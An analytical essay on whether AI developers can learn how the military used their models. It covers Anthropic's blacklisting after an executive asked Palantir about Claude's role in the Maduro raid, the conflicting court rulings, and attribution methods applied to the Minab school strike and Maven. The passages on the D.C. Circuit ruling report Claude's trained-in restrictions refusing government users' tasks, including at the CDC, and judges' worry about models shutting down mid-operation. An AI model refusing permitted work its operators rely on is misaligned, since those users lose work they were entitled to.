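Secrecy is the obvious reason developers may not be told how their models were used, but the contracts matter too. The Intercept obtained heavily redacted copies of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to its report, the companies may receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" to help them develop their technology. The clause is meant to tell developers what the military needs next, and nothing in the published parts requires the Pentagon to report back after an operation.

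The military also gains little by telling developers. A notice could reveal how it chooses targets or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Under an "any lawful use" contract, it would not normally have a breach to report. It might not know which developer to notify, now that Maven draws on several companies' models.

Google heard from its customer only because Gemini kept missing objects. The support staff who handled the request had the information, but as far as is publicly known, nobody at Google treated it as a question about the company's principles until an employee complained.

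### How reliable are anonymous reports?

The reports about Central Command rely on unnamed sources, whose motives are hard to judge. An official who disliked the ban on Anthropic might exaggerate how much the military needed Claude, and so might one defending the administration's decision to allow six months to phase it out.

Many outlets repeat the same reporting, so the number of headlines doesn't show how much independent confirmation a story has. The Jerusalem Post relayed the Google story from The Washington Post, and *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quoted the Journal's list of uses. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* summarises a report citing two sources familiar with the military's use of AI, who could be the same people the Journal spoke to.

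Named sources later provided better support. Emil Michael said that Maven had moved off Claude, which implies that Maven had been using it, and Amodei did not deny that Claude had a role in the campaign. The central claim, that Central Command had Claude and used it, is therefore very likely true. The more specific claim that it used Claude to identify targets still depends mostly on anonymous accounts, and none of them links Claude to a particular strike.

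The Associated Press had stronger evidence from the start because its reporters had internal data as well as interviews. Microsoft later confirmed the sales. A developer deciding whether to open an inquiry should trust an anonymous report backed by records more than one based only on interviews.

### Could the developers have asked sooner?

Critics say the developers learned late because they chose not to ask, although they could have. In *Your AI is Your Rifle*, Poulson argues that selling through Azure gave OpenAI money and "plausible deniability for controversial uses". Microsoft had announced in 2023 that it would sell GPT-4 to US government agencies, so OpenAI had reason to expect military customers long before the Associated Press published its report.

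Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the companies' military policies are vague by design, which preserves "optionality" for their leaders. Her example is a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that used OpenAI's open models. A spokesperson said the trial would have to follow OpenAI's usage policy, but Shoker points out that the policy can be read in several ways. If a company's rules are that loose, finding out what a customer did may not show whether the customer broke them, so the company has less reason to ask.

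Amodei's answer about Iran gives this view some support, because he concluded that the use complied with Anthropic's policies although he didn't know what Claude had done. As The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected, someone who doesn't know how the military used the model can't know whether that use kept to the principle. He may have been relying on the military's general rule that people approve strikes, but that assumes the rule was followed on the day.

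The developers' strongest defense is that they had no right to an answer. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, and Palantir's contract was with the Pentagon. Asking can also harm the developer, as when Anthropic's contact with Palantir after the Venezuela raid became part of its dispute with the Pentagon.

This reply is strong for Central Command but weaker for Azure. OpenAI probably couldn't have made Israel's military explain its work, but Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and closest partner, and OpenAI could have asked it for a list of military customers. Whether it did is not public. The reply fails for Google, which already had the support request in its own files.

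Developers also helped write the contracts that gave them no right to ask whether their models were used in an operation. They may not have had the bargaining power to get that right from the Pentagon, but a company that never tried can't blame secrecy alone for not knowing.

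## What are the consequences of asking how a model was used?

Anthropic is the only company publicly known to have been penalized after an employee asked about a military operation. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave that question as one of its reasons for blacklisting the company, and by late September two courts had ruled opposite ways on the blacklisting. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's contract terms, so nobody can say how much the question contributed to the penalty.

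### What Anthropic asked Palantir

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. In February The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir. Nobody has published what Claude did. Even the America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?*, which takes the Pentagon's side, suggests only that Claude may have helped with the planning.

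A senior administration official told Axios in February that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official took the question as a sign of disapproval, because the raid had involved shooting. Anthropic denied this, and its spokesperson said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon and had raised no concerns with industry partners outside routine technical conversations.

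Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company's "leadership" had questioned a use of its technology. In a court declaration of 17 March, he explained that he meant a comment by one unnamed executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refers only to the "Operation Incident" in its August order, without naming the vendor or the operation, but the details closely match the reported contact with Palantir.

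The court found nothing in the record to show what the executive meant. The executive might have doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation wrong or illegal, or had something else in mind. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the government acted, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An executive could have made a remark during a technical conversation, and someone at Palantir could have heard it as a complaint and passed it on. Michael's version appears to be second-hand, since the executive spoke to Palantir and not to him. Without Palantir's account of the conversation, it's hard to establish more.

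Trump and Caine had described the raid publicly in some detail, and AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that this alone gave anyone at Anthropic good reason to ask whether the company's technology had played a part.

### How the question reached the blacklisting memo

The contract dispute began before the raid, in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and demanded "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. On 15 January, 12 days after the raid, Amodei wrote in an email that the proposed limits reflected how the models behave and that Anthropic was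 "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of the Pentagon's sensitive computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

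At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. Neither man mentioned Palantir or the raid.

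The question to Palantir appeared in the paperwork the following week. In his four-page memo, Michael described a risk that had grown during the negotiations. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits that went beyond the law, claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and turned hostile in the press. Finally, he said this hostile posture was "even further compounded" when Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of its model during active military operations. In his view, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly allowed that use.

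Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter announcing it the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that it received the determination containing the reasoning on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The company therefore had no chance to explain what its executive had meant before the government used the remark against it.

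Michael may not have minded the question as much as the memo suggests. On 4 March, two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei revised contract language and said the two sides were "very close". He would probably not have kept working on a new contract with Anthropic if its question to Palantir had made it unacceptable as a supplier.

Anthropic estimated that the blacklisting would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. No developer is known to have asked about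 an operation after accepting "any lawful use", so there is no good comparison case.

### What the two courts made of it

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The laws define the term in similar words, but only one requires an adversary.

| | District Court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
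| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How the court described the incident | An employee questioned one use and took no further action | A dispute over whether the contract barred the use |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two to one |

In San Francisco, the government argued that Anthropic's questioning, its usage limits and the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had destroyed the Pentagon's trust, and that a supplier the Pentagon couldn't trust might one day poison its own models. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had not explained why asking questions openly would lead to secret sabotage. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking, and held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions" or holds out for particular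 contract terms, even if the Pentagon trusts it less as a result.

Lin also pointed out that many defence suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained in public why it rejected the Pentagon's terms. If that were enough to justify the label, she reasoned, a defence secretary could apply it to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

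Lin's ruling gives limited protection to a developer that asks how its model was used. The District Court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but it based this finding on the company's public criticism and on what it told the Pentagon about its limits. Lin did not decide whether a private question to a contractor about a particular operation counts as protected speech. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so it could lawfully respond to an unwelcome question by buying from someone else.

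The Washington court had been less sympathetic from the start. In April its three judges refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war (MeriTalk).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in September that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. The majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a later dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation", which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as it needed.

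Michael had treated the questioning as a sign of hostility. In Katsas's summary, it matters because it made Claude look unpredictable, whether or not Anthropic bore any ill will. This reason is more respectable but also more worrying for suppliers, because a company can more easily show that it meant no harm than that nobody had cause to feel uncertain.

The majority's use of the incident has some weak points. According to the District Court, Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, so it is unclear what dispute remained when Hegseth acted. Anthropic also cannot change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so a disagreement over the contract could not have altered how Claude performed in that operation and could only have raised doubts about later versions. The word "ongoing" is also odd if the operation was the Maduro raid, which was over within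 a day.

The majority's argument about the refusals was stronger, because a model that declines a task during an operation is a real problem for a military. A Reuters report in Defense News quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly. However, the refusals at the CDC, the main example before the District Court, came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

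Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show a bad motive, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). At the same hearing, Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lin, by contrast, reasoned that if every AI model is a black box, this can't be a reason to single out Anthropic.

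The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. That reasoning doesn't settle what would happen to a supplier that accepted every term and then asked how its model had been used.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled by mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision puts US businesses at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), published in Lawfare, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own words show it had other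 threats in mind.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare.

In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

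### Is a question a kind of veto?

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's terms would give the company "an operational veto". Thayer (2026) made a more careful version of the argument after Lin's decision, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

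The Pentagon can extend this argument to questions. A commander needs to know that a tool will be available for the next operation. A supplier that asks about the last one may be deciding whether it approves, and if it doesn't, it can withhold the next model or leave. A commander who knows this might start planning around the supplier's likely reaction, so a question about a past operation could still affect the next one. Asking about a secret operation also creates a security risk, because it puts pressure on someone with a clearance to reveal classified information.

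This argument is strongest against the arrangement that Michael says Anthropic described on 4 December. Officers don't want to wait for a software company to answer the phone in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could reply that the call would only have loosened a ban, because the use would have been forbidden without an exception. But Anthropic still had the final say on those uses, so "veto" fairly describes its position on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

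It's a poor description of the contact with Palantir. By the government's own account, an executive made a comment to a contractor, and Anthropic then did nothing to stop the use.

The counterargument is that a limit is useless if nobody may ask whether the customer is keeping to it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it depended on the platform partners that had agreed to its limits. Michael himself said those terms were in the contract with the prime contractor. If that contractor was Palantir, Anthropic asked the company that had promised to follow the rules, which most businesses would call contract management. And if the contract clearly allowed the use, as Michael wrote, Palantir or the Pentagon could have said so and ended the matter without revealing anything about the raid.

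If asking how a model was used counted as a hostile act, the government could accept any restriction a developer wanted, because the developer would have no safe way to find out about a breach.

The Pentagon might answer that a supplier who suspects a breach should send a formal notice or go to court rather than ask a contractor informally. This argument has some merit, because a written question to a contracting officer leaves a record of what the company asked, and nobody has to guess at the tone of a remark the Pentagon heard second-hand. But a supplier needs some facts before it can allege a breach, and in January Anthropic would have had few beyond public statements about the raid.

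The Pentagon's solution is for contracts to allow "any lawful use". If the developer sets no limits of its own, it has no breach to look for and loses its main contractual reason to ask. It might still want to know whether its model had made a mistake that killed people, but it would have to ask as a favour.

On balance, the veto argument justifies refusing a supplier a say during an operation, but not treating a question afterwards as a threat, unless the supplier also does something to back it up.

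### What a supplier can still safely ask

No court has held that merely asking how a model was used makes a supplier a security risk. Judge Lin held that it does not under section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit considered the dispute only together with Claude's built-in restrictions and past refusals.

Even so, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for future suppliers. Congress sent all challenges under section 4713 to that court, so its reading will govern every designation under that law unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin is one trial judge interpreting the other law, and other judges don't have to follow her. A defence secretary who wanted to exclude a supplier that asks questions would now have good reason to choose section 4713. The heads of other agencies that buy AI, including those with police powers, could use it too.

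Section 4713 gives suppliers some protection. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier must normally get notice and a chance to respond first, so a company in Anthropic's position could explain what its executive had meant. But the agency head can postpone the notice by citing an urgent national security interest.

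The likely penalty is losing defence work, not the whole business. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic maintains that a designation under section 3252 covers only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

A developer can make it harder for an official to describe its question as a dispute by asking in writing, through the channel its contract provides, and by saying that it is seeking information and not objecting. Some risk would remain, because Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection did not keep the incident out of Michael's memo or the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

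Other developers have probably noticed what happened to Anthropic. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he could turn to vendors who never raised the same concerns. A developer that wants to be one of those vendors has a strong incentive not to ask how its models are used.

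## How can anyone show what the model contributed?

When a reporter asks a developer whether its model had a part in a strike, the question can mean four things. The reporter may want to know whether the unit had access to the model (availability), whether someone used it to prepare that strike (use), whether its output changed what somebody decided (influence), or whether it got something wrong that it should have got right (fault).

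News reports often shift from one kind of claim to another. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists three failures behind the strike: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Overreliance is something people do, so listing it is a claim about influence, but the headline reads as a claim about fault.

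| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: the unit could use the model | Contracts, licence lists, user accounts, the date each model version went live | Integrator and end user |
| Use: someone used it in this operation | Logs that tie a person, a time and a model version to the site; prompts and outputs | End user, integrator or cloud host, depending on the route |
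| Influence: its output changed a decision | Drafts from before and after the output, review times, testimony | End user |
| Fault: it got something wrong that it should have got right | The inputs, the exact output, the true facts, a replay on the same model version | End user has the inputs, integrator the added instructions, developer the model |

Availability is the easiest to show, often from public documents. In May 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract that would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. Palantir announced its work with Anthropic six months later, so a unit could have had Maven without Claude.

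To show that the model was used, an investigator needs a log entry connected to the operation. A search for the operation's name probably won't find it, because an analyst may have typed only a set of coordinates or a catalogue number, weeks before the operation.

Influence is harder to show, because it depends on what people would have done without the model. Occasionally the answer is fairly clear. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept, describes a 2019 US attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were on their way home from work. The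 US military rejected his claim.

Without Maven, the commander would probably not have known about the vehicle, so the software's output very likely changed the decision. That doesn't show Maven was at fault. The software correctly indicated a vehicle, and a person decided that it was a threat. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

An analyst typically reads a language model's summary along with a dozen other documents, and a detail the summary left out may matter more than anything in it. An investigator can compare the target lists from before and after the output, and measure how long someone took to approve the result after seeing the output. A very short review suggests that the person relied on the software, although they may also have known the site for years.

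Palantir's own numbers, from Sankar's claim about planning 1,000 strikes, work out at about 14 seconds per strike for one person using Maven, compared with about four hours of staff time per strike for the old team of 50. Other people may check each target later, so the full review may take longer than 14 seconds. An investigator would want to see records of any later checks.

Testimony is the only evidence of what people believed about the software, but an officer who approved a bad target has a reason to blame the computer, and one who wants to seem careful has a reason to deny relying on it.

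### Replaying the inputs

To find out whether a language model was at fault, investigators can rerun it on the same material. They need the exact model version, the prompt, the documents the software supplied with the prompt, the instructions the integrator added, and the settings. They should repeat the test many times, because the model can give different answers to the same prompt.

If the model calls a site a military base in 97 of 100 runs, its original answer was not a chance result. The investigators then add the missing information, such as a recent photograph, and run the model another 100 times. If the model now calls the site a school, the problem was the data. If it still calls the site a base, the model performed badly. The runs might also show that the model usually mentions some doubt, in which case the analyst may have seen a warning and ignored it.

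Giving the same file to trained analysts who don't know the outcome would also help. If most of them call the site a base too, the model did no worse than the people it was helping.

No single party can do all this, because the military has the documents, the integrator has the instructions, and the developer has the model. The developer can't take classified documents to its own offices, so cleared staff would have to run the replay on the government's side. The replay also gets harder with time. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, as Stan reported. Anthropic presumably still has the version that was running in February, but someone would have to install it again and reconnect it to the documents as they were then.

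### Why "it was used" says little

Take an invented operation in which analysts carry out 20 tasks, such as translating a message or summarising reports about a building. Suppose that each task has a 10 percent chance of involving the model. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The chance that someone used the model somewhere is therefore

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent.

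So the model very likely had some part in the operation, even though analysts do nine in ten tasks without it. A reporter who proves that someone used the model therefore adds little. The chance that it had a part in one particular task, such as deciding what the building was, is still only 10 percent.

The calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of involving the model and that the tasks are independent. Unequal chances barely change the answer. If ten of the tasks never involve the model and the other ten involve it 20 percent of the time, the answer rises to 89 percent.

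Whether the tasks are independent matters much more, because people have habits. Suppose that four analysts do five tasks each, and that each analyst has a 10 percent chance of using the model for every task and otherwise never uses it. The chance that someone used it falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If one analyst does all 20 tasks, it is 10 percent. An average rate of use across the whole army is therefore a poor guide to a small team, and an investigator needs to know who was on duty. But if the integrator's software calls the model automatically, for example to summarise every incoming report, then the model was used in every operation.

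Maven's use in Iran is close to this last case. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there. Proof that Maven supported a strike that went wrong therefore doesn't distinguish that strike from nearly all the others.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

A second invented example starts from error rates. Suppose that staff wrongly list a site as a military target 5 percent of the time when they work with the model, and 2 percent of the time when they work without it. Of 1,000 sites, they get 50 wrong with the model and 20 wrong without it, so 30 of the 50 errors are extra. The excess share is

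(0.05 − 0.02) / 0.05 = 0.6, or 60 percent.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of lung cancer in smokers comes from smoking. If investigators know nothing else about a wrong listing, they can say there is a 60 percent chance it would not have happened without the model.

This works only if the two groups of sites are alike. Armies may turn to the model when they are rushed, and people make more mistakes when rushed. If staff working without the model at the same wartime pace would have got 4 percent wrong, the excess share falls to 20 percent. If they would have got 6 percent wrong, the formula gives a negative number, which means the model reduced errors overall, though it could still have caused a particular one.

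The formula also assumes that the model adds mistakes but never corrects any. If it corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes that people would have made, only 10 of those remain among the 50, and the other 40, or 80 percent, come from the model. So 60 percent is a minimum if the groups are comparable.

Comparing error rates also leaves out volume. If the software lets staff list 1,000 sites in the time they used to need for 200, they make 50 wrong listings instead of 4. By that count, 46 of the 50, or 92 percent, would not have happened without the model. A developer could honestly quote the 60 percent figure, and a critic the 92 percent figure.

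Both error rates are made up, and only a military could measure the real ones. It would have to know which listings were wrong, and it often learns this only when someone outside reports dead civilians. It would also need a large sample, because with 100 sites in each group, the difference between five errors and two could easily be chance. A share like this describes a group of cases, so once investigators have the file for a particular site, the file is better evidence about that site than the percentage.

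### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) records at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

The local governor put the strike at 10:45, an hour after the campaign began, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A site that US forces hit so early was almost certainly on a target list before the war started, so a search of the logs for 28 February alone would miss the work that put it on the list.

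Outside investigators learned a good deal about the weapon within days. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded on 7 March that the attackers had used highly accurate guided munitions, not weapons that had gone astray. A visual investigation republished in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* identified at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile from video and satellite images. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official offered evidence. Since the missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed, the mistake was probably in the choice of target.

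The official inquiry has been much slower. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the site of the school, yet the Pentagon had released no findings 120 days later. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. By 13 July, members of Congress were publicly demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

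The fullest account comes from officials who worked on the unreleased review and described three failures to Bloomberg in September. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account.

Bad intelligence and old satellite images had the same result. US databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But by 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base next to it, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the notes. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

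The other failure was overreliance on Maven. Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it recommended the site as a first-day target. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some users at Central Command expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though the officials couldn't say why.

Few people were left to catch the mistake. The Pentagon's civilian harm staff had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

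The evidence that the data were out of date is very strong, because anyone can check the satellite images and the school's website. The evidence of overreliance is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters and might prefer to share the blame with a supplier. But those officials also blamed their own department's databases and staffing, so it is less likely that they were simply trying to shift responsibility.

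Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion about the United States, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". This finding concerns the state, and what it means for a supplier is a separate legal question.

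### What Minab shows about Maven and Claude

| Claim | Maven | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Yes | Yes, inside Maven |
| Use | Yes, according to officials | Very likely in the campaign; unknown for this site |
| Influence | Probable, because some users expected it to catch errors | Unknown |
| Fault | Disputed | Unknown |

Maven didn't create the wrong entry, which was in the database years before the war, so its excess share of the mislisting is zero. It is more useful to compare how often staff miss a wrong entry when they work with Maven and when they work without it. Officials seem to think Maven made staff more likely to miss the error, by speeding up the work and by giving some people a false sense that the software was checking for them.

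It is harder to say whether the school would have been hit without Maven. Planners working by hand would probably have struck fewer sites on the first day. But the compound was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, the kind of target planners would have put near the top of any list.

Whether Maven was at fault depends partly on what it was for. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems mostly worked as programmed and the people using them may not have been able to keep up. This is a good answer to the charge that the software malfunctioned, but a weaker one to the charge that someone designed it badly for the job. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many possible targets as they can. A tool used that way can work as designed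 and still leave people too little time to notice details such as a playground.

Almost none of this applies to Claude. Maven's other software could have handled the Minab site without a language model, and no public evidence shows that anyone asked Claude about the site.

*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said in June that he didn't know Claude's role, which is believable, since Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. He also said that a human makes the final decision, but this doesn't help to establish Claude's part, because it would be true whether Claude had summarised the whole file or nobody had opened it.

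If the logs still exist, the Pentagon or Palantir could search them for any request to Claude before 28 February that mentioned the compound. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has given no public answer, citing its investigation.

Finding such a request would show that the model was used, but not that it was at fault. If an analyst asked Claude to summarise the file and Claude described a Revolutionary Guard facility, it would have accurately summarised an inaccurate database. Claude couldn't have mentioned the 2019 notes if nobody had given them to it, and a model on a closed network can't look up a school's website. But if the file included the 2018 image, or a remark about children, and Claude left it out, the model would share the blame. A replay could distinguish between these two possibilities,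 probably better than any amount of testimony.

### The Airwars study of Somalia

Researchers can compare many strikes instead of examining one, as Shabibi did for an earlier version of Maven in Somalia. According to Manson's book, the military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The software had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures.

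| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike.

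Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without AI. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

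The study also can't show which strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Of the four claims, it establishes little beyond availability. The rise from 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5 reflects about nine strikes in the earlier period and about thirty in the later one, and with numbers that small the difference could well be chance. The death counts are minimums, so better local reporting could raise them even if the real toll stayed the same.

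The Intercept's version of the study, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, and it is a problem for people who sell military AI as a way to protect civilians. The same data don't show that Maven increased harm, although a reader could easily take both headlines to mean that. A stronger design would add a country where Trump loosened the rules but Maven wasn't yet in use. If deaths per strike rose less there, that would strengthen the case that Maven contributed to the increase elsewhere.

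The software used in Somalia was computer vision, so the results provide very little evidence about language models such as Claude, which became part of Maven years later.

### Tracing a missile and tracing a model

Weapons are much easier for investigators to trace. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends people into war zones to photograph weapons and copy down their serial numbers and other markings. It asks the manufacturer who bought each weapon, then asks that buyer who bought it from them, and so on until someone has no record or won't answer. The method also works for components, such as a chip inside a drone.

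This works because a missile leaves fragments at the scene, where someone other than the army that fired it may be able to collect them. The manufacturer also has its own sales records. A language model leaves no physical evidence at the scene, and the traces of its use are on computers that belong to the military under investigation or to its contractor.

A serial number also belongs to one object, but thousands of people can use the same version of a model at once. The version number identifies the product, as the name "Tomahawk" does. To identify a single use, an investigator needs a log entry, preferably from a signed log whose fingerprint an outsider holds.

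A part's presence also proves more than a model's. A cruise missile can't find its target without its guidance system, so a guidance chip in the wreckage clearly contributed to the strike. An analyst can work without a language model, and may have ignored its answer. Even for a missile part, though, tracing doesn't establish fault. At Minab, the weapon's accuracy is evidence against a guidance failure. Nobody yet has that kind of evidence about Claude.

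### What Palantir has added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that should rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies, according to Torpey. By November the company was including civilian protection in its sales pitch. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connected this with the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

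Erfan treats the new features as a repair of exactly the gap that contributed to the strike. That is reasonable, but a later repair doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective. It does show that such a check was possible, which weakens any argument that nobody could have expected software to do this. How much the check would have helped at Minab depends on what Maven could read. The 2019 notes were in a separate system, and a check without access to that system would have missed them.

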